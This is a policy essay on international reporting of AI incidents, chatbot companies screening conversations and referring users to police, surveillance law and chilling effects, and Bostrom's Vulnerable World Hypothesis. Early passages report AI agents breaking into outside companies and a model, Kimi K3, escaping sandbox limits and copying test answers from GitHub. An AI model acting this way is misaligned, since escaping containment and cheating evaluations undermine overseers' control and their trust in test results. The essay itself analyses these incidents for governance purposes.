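Other critics think existing law is enough. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters in October that the AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to CNA. The Act gives the Commission powers over any company that sells in Europe, but lawyers still dispute whether its reporting duty covers the Hugging Face break-in. A European law also can't require the US or China to warn other countries, such as Kenya.

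AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, makes a stronger version of the argument. Cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports its director, Matthias Spielkamp, as saying that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He thinks the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions, under European law and existing laws against hacking, would quickly end the irresponsible behaviour.

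Spielkamp is right that governments don't need to wait, but penalties can't replace warnings. A fine in 2028 doesn't help a water company that has to disconnect its software tonight, and heavy penalties may make developers slower to admit what happened. International agreements also don't always take years. The nuclear Convention took five months, largely because states only had to agree to send a warning. An agency with inspectors would take much longer to set up.

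LeCun, who did not sign the scientists' letter, regards the break-ins mainly as engineering failures. The letter partly supports his view. According to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, the letter calls the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" and says that stronger sandboxes and procedures could have prevented them.

If LeCun is right, that weakens the case for an AI version of the IAEA but not the case for a registry. Aviation reporting deals mostly with ordinary mistakes, and it works because airlines can learn from each other's. InfoCom lists similar failures at several AI companies. Meta's Muse Spark broke into an outside company because of a testing error like Anthropic's. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got past the limits of a sandbox based on the British AI Security Institute's testing framework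 and copied test answers from GitHub. Others using that framework would want to know how this happened.

The hardest objection to answer is that a few powerful states or companies would run the body for their own benefit. They have the models, the experts and most of the evidence, so the body can't do much without them. The IAEA's statute reserves seats on its board for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and an AI agency might have to offer the US and China something similar to get them to join. The policy memo on a US–China system goes further and proposes that developers from the two countries review the reports, so companies would help judge their own failures.

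Smaller countries have reason to be wary of this, because they could end up supplying reports about their hospitals and banks to a body whose leading members decide which warnings to send back. The UN declaration acknowledges this imbalance by calling for every region to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation, but it doesn't specify who would pay.

The test-ban network addresses part of the problem by letting every country that has signed the treaty obtain the stations' raw data as well as the organisation's conclusions, so a small state with a few good seismologists can check the analysis itself. Copying this for AI is harder because, unlike seismic data, an agent's logs may include what people typed. Sharing raw logs with every member would make it harder for a powerful state to suppress a warning, but it would also give dozens of governments the private conversations of other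 countries' citizens.

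## How monitoring AI becomes monitoring people

Misuse of an AI model shows up in what people type, so a company that monitors its chatbot for signs of a planned attack has to read its users' conversations or scan them with software. Almost none of those users are planning an attack, and many of them tell the chatbot private things they wouldn't put in an email.

### How the purposes multiply

A company usually starts reading conversations for a reason few people would dispute, such as preventing a murder. To judge a suspicious message, its reviewers need the messages around it and some idea of who wrote them, so the company keeps both. Other people then learn that the records exist and ask for them, and each new use seems minor compared with what the company already does.

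OpenAI's rules on calling the police show how this can happen within about a year. In 2025 the company announced that it might refer users to law enforcement over an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, Futurism reported. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), it wasn't referring people at risk of harming themselves at the start of September 2025, for privacy reasons. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) raised the possibility of involving the police when a user under 18 was in acute distress. By April 2026 OpenAI no longer required a user to mention a target, a method or a time before referring them. It has also built "safety summaries", which carry warning signs from one chat into later ones. For now these cover only self-harm and harm to others, but the company may explore similar methods for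 biology and cybersecurity.

There is a reasonable case for every one of these steps, and someone asked to judge only the latest would probably approve it.

Outsiders want the records too. In May 2025 a US court hearing *The New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted themselves. By April 2026 OpenAI (2026) had a published procedure for lawyers seeking user data in civil cases. Government requests have grown fastest of all, as the company's half-yearly figures show:

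| Government requests to OpenAI | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For account details, such as names and payments | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| For content, such as conversations and files | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency requests | 1 | 10 | 28 |

The total rose about elevenfold, from 71 in OpenAI's report for late 2024 to 794 on its *Trust & transparency* page for early 2026. ChatGPT's user base also grew a lot, but by far less than that. The numbers are still tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and OpenAI doesn't grant every request. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for content and one of the ten emergency requests. These figures exclude US national security requests, which companies may report only in broad ranges (0 to 249, in this case).

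Function creep is the gradual use of a system or its data for purposes beyond the one that justified it. Most of the growth in the table may not count. A detective who gets a warrant for a murder suspect's chats is doing what detectives have long done with letters and phone records. Lowering the threshold for reporting violence isn't quite function creep either, since the system reaches more people but its purpose stays the same. Storing everyone's deleted chats for a copyright case is clearly function creep. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops argued in 2021 that function creep differs from ordinary innovation because the change is hard to notice while it happens and people could reasonably have objected to it.

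### From a flagged message to a police visit

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company screens conversations for possible violations with automated tools, including classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and matching against known files. Trained staff then read whatever the tools flag, along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour, and can dismiss the case, ban the account or escalate it. OpenAI investigates a smaller group of cases more deeply, takes advice from mental health experts on the difficult ones, and notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Users can appeal against a ban, but OpenAI describes no equivalent appeal against a referral to the police, who might already have acted on it by the time the user learned of it.

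OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 but gave no earlier figure for comparison, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. It also did not say how many of the referrals led to an arrest, a welfare check or nothing. Its first Community Safety Report is due in early 2027, with updates every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

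OpenAI voluntarily referred 200 cases to the police in three months, far more than the 28 emergency requests it received in the previous six months. Its table of government requests therefore leaves out most of the urgent communication between the company and the police. Anthropic's table also leaves out voluntary referrals.

Reports of child sexual abuse material are far more common. OpenAI filed 126,597 of them in the first half of 2026, some about the same user or image. OpenAI says these reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house that reviews them and sends them on to the police. US law requires companies to report this material when they find it, but no comparable federal law requires them to report a user who talks about violence.

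### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user in British Columbia, Canada, who had described scenes of gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. OpenAI banned the account but told nobody, because it had found no credible or imminent planning, and the user opened a second account.

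On 10 February 2026, the user, by then 18, killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge: her mother and half-brother at home, then five children and an education assistant at the secondary school. She then killed herself. OpenAI contacted the Canadian police after learning of the attack.

Later that month OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had changed its referral rules several months earlier and would report the account if it found it today, according to Malay Mail's *OpenAI says it would now alert police over potential threats* (2026). BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that Canada's justice minister had threatened new legislation unless the company changed its approach quickly. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

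Families filed seven lawsuits in California that month, alleging that OpenAI kept quiet "because reporting one case would mean reporting thousands" (Daily Tribune, *OpenAI facing 'waves' of lawsuits over mass shooting*, 2026). Another 30 suits followed in September, after OpenAI, according to British Columbia's premier, withdrew from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province sued on 21 September, and no court has yet tested its allegations. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the complaint alleges that the staff who read the chats judged the user a credible risk and recommended calling the police, but OpenAI's leaders overruled them.

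British Columbia's government also wants the chat logs, which OpenAI has given to the police but refuses to share with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province has an obvious reason to ask, but its request adds another party, with another purpose, to those seeking one person's conversations.

Nobody can say whether a call from OpenAI to police in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. Police had already visited the household several times over mental health concerns. They might have treated OpenAI's report as another such concern, or it might have persuaded them to act.

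### The Florida arrest

On 26 September 2026 a woman in Lee County, Florida, allegedly wrote to Anthropic's Claude that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office. The next day she allegedly mentioned a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, a human reviewer judged the threat credible, and the company told the police, who detained her at home without incident. Court records list a felony charge on 30 September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*.

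She told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. This could matter in court, because the Florida law applies to threats that someone sends or posts in a way that lets another person view them. A threat in a locked notebook wouldn't obviously qualify. If a court decides that a message to Claude does, one reason could be that Anthropic's staff can read it. In that case, the monitoring would have helped create the offence as well as detect it.

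At least two other conversations with Claude had reached the police since August. In San Antonio, police arrested a 22-year-old over queries about shooting at a nearby elementary school. In San Francisco, a user threatened Anthropic's chief executive and claimed to have bought a rifle, but police neither arrested nor charged him. In another Florida case, OpenAI reported a man to the FBI for talking about killing his ex-girlfriend, and he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation.

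Tom's Hardware also notes that Anthropic's report on government requests describes emergencies as involving a danger of death or serious physical injury, while its privacy policy, in force since 10 September, allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to any person "or to property". Threats to property cover a much wider range of conduct, including some kinds of protest.

### Duty to warn, and the cost of warning

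Those who want companies to report more can point to an existing duty. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who learns that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. British Columbia argues that OpenAI was well placed to do something similar. It had the user's name, email address and approximate location, its staff had read the messages, and its privacy policy already allowed it to tell the authorities, although it wasn't required to.

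Unlike a therapist, who knows the patient and can ask a follow-up question, a reviewer at OpenAI sees text from a stranger who may be writing a novel. Even a very accurate detector mostly flags harmless people when it screens hundreds of millions of users, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

False reports to police can harm the people reported. OpenAI has argued that an unannounced police visit can be distressing, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). Such a visit can also be dangerous in the US, where officers may arrive expecting an armed suspect. Futurism raises the possibility that someone could pose as an enemy and type threats into ChatGPT to get police to raid the enemy's home.

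Losing confidentiality may also lead to deaths. The economist Griffin Edwards (2014) compared US states that adopted mandatory duty-to-warn laws for therapists, at different times, with states that didn't, and estimated that the laws increased homicides by about 5%. Edwards attributes the increase to some dangerous patients avoiding treatment or hiding their thoughts, and some therapists avoiding dangerous patients. This is one study of state-level data, and other changes in those states could account for part of the result. But it is a reason to doubt that more reporting always means less violence. A person who stops confiding in a chatbot also loses any encouragement it gave them to seek help.

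The case for reporting is therefore strongest for specific, credible threats that a person has reviewed. But the Tumbler Ridge account didn't meet OpenAI's narrow test, and the company had to loosen its criteria to cover accounts like it. Every time a company loosens its criteria, it will also report people who would never have hurt anyone, and the public can't tell how many without figures on outcomes.

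### Telling enforcement from control

An instrument of control is a monitoring system whose operator can use it to steer, punish or silence people for ends other than the declared threat, without effective challenge. The definition depends on what the operator can do, so good intentions don't settle the matter. Four tests help to separate such a system from legitimate enforcement:

- Purpose: does the operator use the data only for the threat that justified collecting it?
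- Target: does it pick people out for something they did or threatened, or for their opinions, religion or ethnicity?
- Contestability: can those affected find out, and can someone independent overturn the decision?
- Consequence: is what happens to them in proportion to the evidence, and does anyone check that evidence first?

A system is an instrument of control if it fails the contestability test and at least one of the purpose and target tests. The fourth test measures how much harm the system does.

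China's reporting duty for AI providers, covered earlier, has the wrong target. The same rules require AI output to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity. Chinese courts have jailed peaceful critics on such charges. A provider can comply by using the same kinds of classifiers and review teams as OpenAI, with a different list of topics.

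In Xinjiang, Chinese police have used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to single out members of the region's Muslim minorities. Human Rights Watch (2019) reverse-engineered the police app connected to it and found that the app flagged people who used a lot of electricity, avoided their own front door or had WhatsApp on their phones. Police interrogated some of the people it flagged and sent some to detention camps.

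Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert operations. The company took these as evidence of a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent. Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026) adds that the effort involved hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and that its methods included forged documents and abusive complaints against critics. OpenAI discovered this campaign of repression by reading a user's conversations, which is a real argument for monitoring. But the abusive complaints are a warning, because any channel for reporting dangerous people will also receive reports from those who want to silence someone.

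Democracies build such systems too. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared the Xinjiang platform with five other AI systems, in the US, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel and Russia. It found features that enable authoritarian practices in democratic and autocratic countries alike, in different combinations, although the researchers had expected them to vary a lot with the type of government. They include police use of administrative data, gaps in regulation, and staff who ignore the procedures meant to keep humans in charge. Splitting a system among many owners didn't reliably help, because it also made it harder to hold anyone responsible. The study included only systems with enough public documentation, so it can't show how common these features are.

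The American system in that comparison, run by Flock Safety, reads number plates. Police departments mostly justify the cameras as a way to find stolen cars and missing people. In May 2025 a Texas sheriff's office searched more than 83,000 of them across the country for a woman, giving as its reason that she had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, later published records showing that deputies had opened a death investigation into the fetus and had asked prosecutors about charging her. It also found that more than 50 agencies had run searches connected with protests.

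| Case | Purpose | Target | Contestability | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company refers a violent threat | Kept | A specific statement | In court if charged, but not beforehand | Police visit, perhaps a charge |
| Texas plate search | Exceeded | A woman who had had an abortion | None at the time, as she didn't know | Possible prosecution |
| China's reporting duty | Includes political control | Political speech as well as crime | Weak, as courts answer to the Communist Party | From a closed account to prison |
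| Xinjiang platform | Counter-terrorism, stretched to daily life | An ethnic and religious minority | None | Interrogation or detention |

On this evidence, the referrals by OpenAI and Anthropic look like enforcement, though they are weak on contestability. But very little in the technology limits them to enforcement. It would take an engineer an afternoon to add "abortion" or "protest" to the subjects a classifier flags, so protection has to come from company policy and the law.

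### What courts require

European courts have considered this problem mainly in cases about phone and internet records. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that intercepting communications in bulk doesn't automatically violate the right to privacy. The court divided the process into four stages: collecting the messages, filtering them with search terms, having analysts read the results, and keeping or sharing what they find. The intrusion grows at each stage, so a state must show at each one that its actions are necessary and proportionate. An independent body must authorise the operation before it starts, and others must supervise it and later review it.

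The UK's regime failed on three points. A minister, rather than an independent body, approved the warrants, the applications didn't specify the categories of search terms, and analysts could search for a named person without prior internal approval.

The EU's Court of Justice was stricter in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020). It held that governments can't make telecoms companies keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime, even serious crime. They can require it only when there is a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The order must be limited in time, and a court or independent body must be able to review it. Automated analysis of everyone's data has to meet the same conditions, and a human must re-examine any match before the authorities act against the person.

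The court has since loosened one part of that ruling. In 2020 it let governments require companies to keep everyone's IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections), but only to fight serious crime and serious threats to public security. In 2024, in another case that La Quadrature du Net brought, it let governments use the addresses to identify people suspected of illegally sharing copyrighted works, as long as companies store them strictly apart from other data. The court had reasons for treating the two uses differently, but the permitted purpose had widened from serious crime to file sharing in under four years.

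These judgments bind governments, so they don't directly stop a company from screening its own chatbot. They would matter if a European state ordered every AI company to scan all conversations for threats. Such an order would probably be harder to defend in court than data retention was, because conversations reveal far more than a list of calls. In *Schrems* (2015), the EU court held that giving authorities general access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to privacy.

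In the US, the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, so it doesn't stop a company from reading its own users' chats. In the 1970s, the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* and *Smith v. Maryland* that people have no constitutional protection for the bank records and dialled numbers they hand over to a company. The Court limited this "third-party doctrine" in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), where it required a warrant for a week or more of phone location records because they reveal so much about a person's life. In 2010, a federal appeals court had already required a warrant for the contents of emails. By that reasoning, chat histories should be protected too. OpenAI's reports treat warrants as the normal requirement for chat histories and subpoenas, which are easier to obtain, as the requirement for account details.

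None of this stops a company from volunteering information. The Stored Communications Act generally bars communications providers from giving the government their users' messages, but it allows disclosure when a provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires it without delay. OpenAI's (2026) own policy also allows disclosure in response to government requests only under valid legal process or in an emergency of this kind.

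A law that forced AI companies to search for dangerous users might give those users more protection in court. American courts have generally accepted evidence from reports of child abuse images, partly because the law requires companies to report what they find but not to look for it. If Congress required AI companies to look, a defendant could argue that the company was acting on behalf of the police and needed a warrant.

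### Whether people change what they read and say

Monitoring can lead people to avoid lawful subjects because someone might be watching, even if nobody ever flags them. Researchers call this a chilling effect. The best evidence comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the scale of the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance to millions of people at once.

Jonathon Penney (2016) tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and the Taliban, from January 2012 to August 2014. Views had risen to about 2.8 million a month just before Edward Snowden's June 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance. In the next two months they fell by more than a fifth, to below 2.2 million, and the upward trend didn't resume as before. Views of less sensitive articles about US security agencies fell much less, which makes it less likely that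 people were just losing interest in Wikipedia. Still, the study can't fully separate the effect of fear of surveillance from the effect of changes in the news about terrorism.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar pattern in Google searches in the US and 40 of its trading partners. Searches fell most for terms that people had rated as both personally sensitive and likely to interest the government.

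Both studies measured what people read, whereas Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) tested their willingness to speak. She reminded a randomly chosen group of her 255 participants that the government might monitor what they did online, then showed everyone an invented Facebook post about US air strikes. Among participants who thought surveillance was justified, those who had seen the reminder were less willing to comment when they believed that most people disagreed with them. Random assignment makes this stronger causal evidence than the Wikipedia figures, but the experiment took place in one sitting and measured what people said they would do.

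A German poll asked about confidential advice, which is closer to how many people use chatbots. In 2008, when Germany required phone companies to keep everyone's call records for six months, 52% of about 1,000 people told the pollster Forsa that the law would probably keep them from contacting a drug counsellor, psychotherapist or marriage counsellor by phone or email. Opponents of the law had commissioned the poll, and people often behave differently from what they tell pollsters. But the phone companies kept only the numbers and times of calls, while an AI company keeps the conversation itself, and after the arrest in Florida its users know that someone may read it.

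## Does the risk of catastrophe justify surveillance of everyone?

If mass surveillance would save a billion lives, a government might accept that it would also stop some people from phoning drug counsellors. The best-known argument of this kind starts from a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The paper's claim is more limited than a call for such surveillance, though people often cite it as one.

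### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Inventions can't be undone, and Bostrom thinks luck explains why nobody has drawn a black ball yet.

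His main example is an alternative history of the atom bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. Banning nuclear physics would only have delayed the spread of the secret, and no government could have collected every piece of glass, so sooner or later someone would have destroyed a city.

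The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation, Bostrom means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

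- States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible, even crimes that more than 99% of the population strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

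Black balls come in four types, and watching everyone would help with some much more than others.

| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's example | Would watching everyone help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few malicious people can cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Yes, this is the main case for it |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to use enormous force | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to reply | Unclear, and it could make war more likely |
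| 2b | Huge numbers of people each have a reason to do slight damage | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide | Often unnecessary, as states can punish polluters afterwards |
| 0 | Well-meaning people cause a disaster by accident | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Not directly, as nobody is plotting anything |

The case for watching everyone therefore rests mostly on Type 1. A technology is Type 1 if it makes moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions, civilisation probably wouldn't last more than a few years.

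### The freedom tag

Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what stopping every such attacker might require. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer through the tag or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP.

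He doesn't recommend building it. The paper concludes that the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. It barely discusses the downsides and leaves the overall verdict open. Bostrom and van der Merwe also don't judge the balance in *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021).

People have still read the paper as advocacy. Cherwell's *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor* (2019) reported that Bostrom had argued for mass surveillance in a TED talk, but also quoted him as saying that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". In a later interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, he said he chose the tag's name to emphasise how Orwellian it was. He also said that his gut sympathies are with people who resist the state, but that he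 doesn't know which arrangement would make the future go best and is "more on the agnostic end".

### The argument in four premises

A full argument for watching everyone needs more than the hypothesis:

1. Some technology will let small groups devastate civilisation.
2. Some people would use it.
3. Only near-total preventive policing would stop them.
4. The loss this averts outweighs the cost of the policing.

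Bostrom regards the first premise as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He accepts the second premise and a version of the third, but he doesn't assert the fourth.

**The first premise** could be wrong. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) describes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that it is extremely unlikely that any technology will make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the world stays as loosely governed as it is. Someone might add that if an easy route to ruin existed, it would have occurred naturally in the past four billion years.

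Nielsen replies that natural processes explore possibilities at random, whereas people who understand a subject know where to look. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire is unknown there, and the idea seems absurd. Then chemists learn that burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so anyone with a little oxygen and an intense spark could burn the planet's surface.

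This shows only that a black ball could exist without anyone suspecting it. In an interview with Gulan Media, Bostrom said that AI and biotechnology are still "at least a little bit off" from making civilisation that vulnerable.

**The second premise** is hard to deny in its weakest form. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, which is over 8,000 people worldwide. Very few of them could do it today. Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and neither caused destruction close to that scale. Most violent groups also want things, such as territory or power, that they couldn't get in a ruined world. But a Type 1 technology by definition needs little skill to use, so past failures are only weak evidence that future attempts would fail.

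In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that the number of people who would want to end civilisation isn't fixed. Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule creates a significant share of them, so oppressive surveillance could produce more of the attackers it is meant to catch. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence for the effect, which Ćirković doesn't measure.

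Bostrom's reasoning suggests that a change in the number of willing attackers would have to be large to matter. He estimates that halving the number would cut Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many attackers a future black ball would need. It might be one or many thousands, and he treats each tenfold step in that range as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers covers only 0.3 of a tenfold step, which removes 10% of the risk if the range spans three steps and 5% if it spans six. By the same reasoning, repression that doubled the number of attackers would increase the risk by only a similar amount.

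### Whether only surveillance would work

The third premise is the weakest, because the world has already controlled one very dangerous technology without watching everyone. Nielsen recounts the weapons designer Ted Taylor's description of a crude nuclear bomb that needed about a dozen kilograms of plutonium oxide, some high explosive and a few things from a hardware shop. Plutonium is the only one of these that is really hard to get, and controls on it have helped keep terrorists from getting nuclear weapons.

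Biology may offer similar control points. In the TED interview, which Amara transcribes, Bostrom suggests that laboratories could send their designs to four or five places in the world that make DNA to order, instead of each owning a synthesis machine. Good air filters, quick detection of outbreaks and vaccines that companies can produce in weeks would also make a new pathogen much less dangerous. Bostrom supports speeding up protective technologies like these and slowing down dangerous ones.

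Ćirković would go further and map possible technologies in advance, so that people can identify the catastrophic ones and avoid developing them. The history of nuclear energy shows how hard that could be. Ernest Rutherford, a founder of nuclear physics, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine" in a speech. Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction after reading about the speech in a newspaper. A detailed public map could also help an attacker choose a target.

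Bostrom replies that each of these alternatives covers only some cases. Controls on materials fail if the ingredients are everywhere, as with glass and batteries. Secrecy fails when someone else makes the same discovery, and the threat of prison doesn't deter a person who is willing to die. He concludes that a *general* ability to stop Type 1 threats, including ones nobody has foreseen, needs extremely effective policing. That conclusion is reasonable, but it is narrower than the third premise because it doesn't show that any particular threat, such as an engineered virus, requires surveillance of everyone.

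Surveillance might not stop the attackers either. Camera footage can show that someone is wiring up a bomb, but a person growing a dangerous virus may look just like a person developing a vaccine. Bostrom acknowledges that success depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are and whether they look different from lawful activity. He still thinks existing technology, fully used, could deal with a considerable share of Type 1 threats.

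That is harder than it sounds because each of his steps is tenfold. Stopping 90% of attackers moves the world by one step, and stopping 99% moves it by two. If the uncertainty spans three to six steps, stopping 99% of attackers removes only a third to two-thirds of the risk. If one attacker can kill billions, the system has to catch practically every attacker in every country, and a single state that refuses to take part could defeat it.

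Mistaking innocent people for plotters would also do severe harm. Bostrom expects that after a few cities were destroyed, the public would probably support imprisoning 100 innocent people for every real plotter. At that ratio, 8,000 plotters would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners.

### Tyranny as a catastrophe

The fourth premise has to account for the harm surveillance could do if the wrong people controlled it. Governments have fallen because citizens could organise in secret and because soldiers and officials changed sides. A government that could see every meeting and message could stop both.

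Bostrom told UnHerd in 2023 that, if it were bad enough, a global surveillance dystopia that nobody could ever overthrow might count as an existential catastrophe, a category that also includes human extinction. He added that AI could let a regime work out what each citizen thinks of it, and perhaps make itself immune to overthrow. Global governance would add to the risk by leaving dissidents no foreign country to flee to.

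Waiting to build the surveillance system until a black ball appears wouldn't fully solve this, because a dangerous discovery could spread within days and the system would take years to build. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and using only a little of its power. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", which is a risk even if nobody intends to use the system that way. But he also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might *reduce* the risk of tyranny, by making it less likely that a frightened government builds something worse in a crisis.

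### Comparing the two losses

Let D be the loss if civilisation is devastated and T the loss if a lasting tyranny takes over. Suppose surveillance lowers the chance of devastation by d and raises the chance of lasting tyranny by t. Leaving aside everyday costs, such as money, privacy and wrongful arrests, surveillance reduces the total expected loss only if

d × D > t × T

or, put another way, if d / t is greater than T / D. The figures below are invented.

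| Fall in the chance of devastation (d) | Rise in the chance of tyranny (t) | Badness of tyranny relative to devastation (T / D) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 1 point | 1 | For surveillance, 5 to 1 |
| 5 points | 1 point | 10 | Against, 2 to 1 |
| 5 points | 5 points | 1 | Even |
| 1 point | 2 points | ¼ | For surveillance, 2 to 1 |

The first two rows differ only in how bad tyranny is, and that difference reverses the verdict. The everyday harms of surveillance would count against it in every row.

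It is easy to overestimate d. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a Type 1 technology will devastate civilisation this century if nobody acts to prevent it. If defences and controls on materials halve that risk, and surveillance halves what is left, then d is 2.5 percentage points. If tyranny were twice as bad as devastation, surveillance would do more harm than good once it raised the chance of tyranny by more than 1.25 points.

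The added risk of tyranny, t, is also easy to underestimate because it builds up for as long as the system exists. An added risk of 0.1% a year comes to nearly 10% over a century. A vaccine or some other defence might end the original threat, so d would stop growing while t continued to rise. Few governments would willingly dismantle a system that had also nearly eliminated ordinary crime. But if Bostrom is right that a careful project could prevent a worse one, t could be negative, and both terms would favour surveillance.

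People will also disagree about T / D. Civilisation could probably recover from losing 15% of its population, but a permanent tyranny by definition doesn't end. People who give great weight to future generations may therefore think the tyranny much worse, while those who care mainly about people alive today may prefer living under a tyrant to a one-in-seven chance of dying. If the technology could kill everyone, civilisation couldn't recover from either outcome.

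Bostrom gives no figure for d or t, and history is little help in estimating them because no worldwide surveillance state has ever existed. The Texas number-plate search shows how easily a system can be used for a new purpose, but it is little evidence of how likely permanent tyranny is. Without values for d and t, the comparison can't clearly favour surveillance or clearly rule it out.

### Watching people or watching inputs

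The argument looks much stronger when applied to scarce inputs. In the example above, defences and controls on materials removed five points of risk before surveillance removed 2.5, and did so without recording anyone's conversations. A register of DNA orders would show what laboratories are making but would be of little use to a government looking for its critics.

For AI, the best input to monitor depends on the danger. Bostrom suggests that a race to build superintelligent machines could be a Type 2a problem, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing its lead to a less careful rival. Putting surveillance tags on everyone would do little to prevent this. Inspectors could learn more by monitoring large data centres, where they can count the chips.

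The danger that a lone person uses AI to design a pathogen is closer to Type 1. Counting chips would miss that person, but they would probably still have to get the DNA from somewhere. A cyberattack may need no scarce input, so the main protection has to be better defences.

Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures, including closer tracking of biological materials and equipment and background checks for staff in certain laboratories. Background checks involve watching only a small group of people who have chosen that work. They could be especially useful in the first few years after a dangerous discovery, when using it may still take specialist skills and equipment. Bostrom warns that this protection might be temporary, because it would weaken considerably if anyone could buy a cheap DNA synthesiser. He would therefore rather leave synthesis to a few closely monitored providers.

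## When the monitoring is done by AI

Bostrom's imagined world of neck-worn cameras depends on AI to interpret the recordings, because no government could hire enough people to watch them all. AI developers have the same problem on a smaller scale, and the largest already use AI monitors.

Checking the 481 million agent transcripts that Anthropic searched after its break-ins would take people about eight million hours at one a minute, a year's work for more than 4,500 people. Al Bayan, relaying an Axios story, reports that an analysis of the Hugging Face break-in found that the agents generated too much activity for people to monitor realistically without other AI systems.

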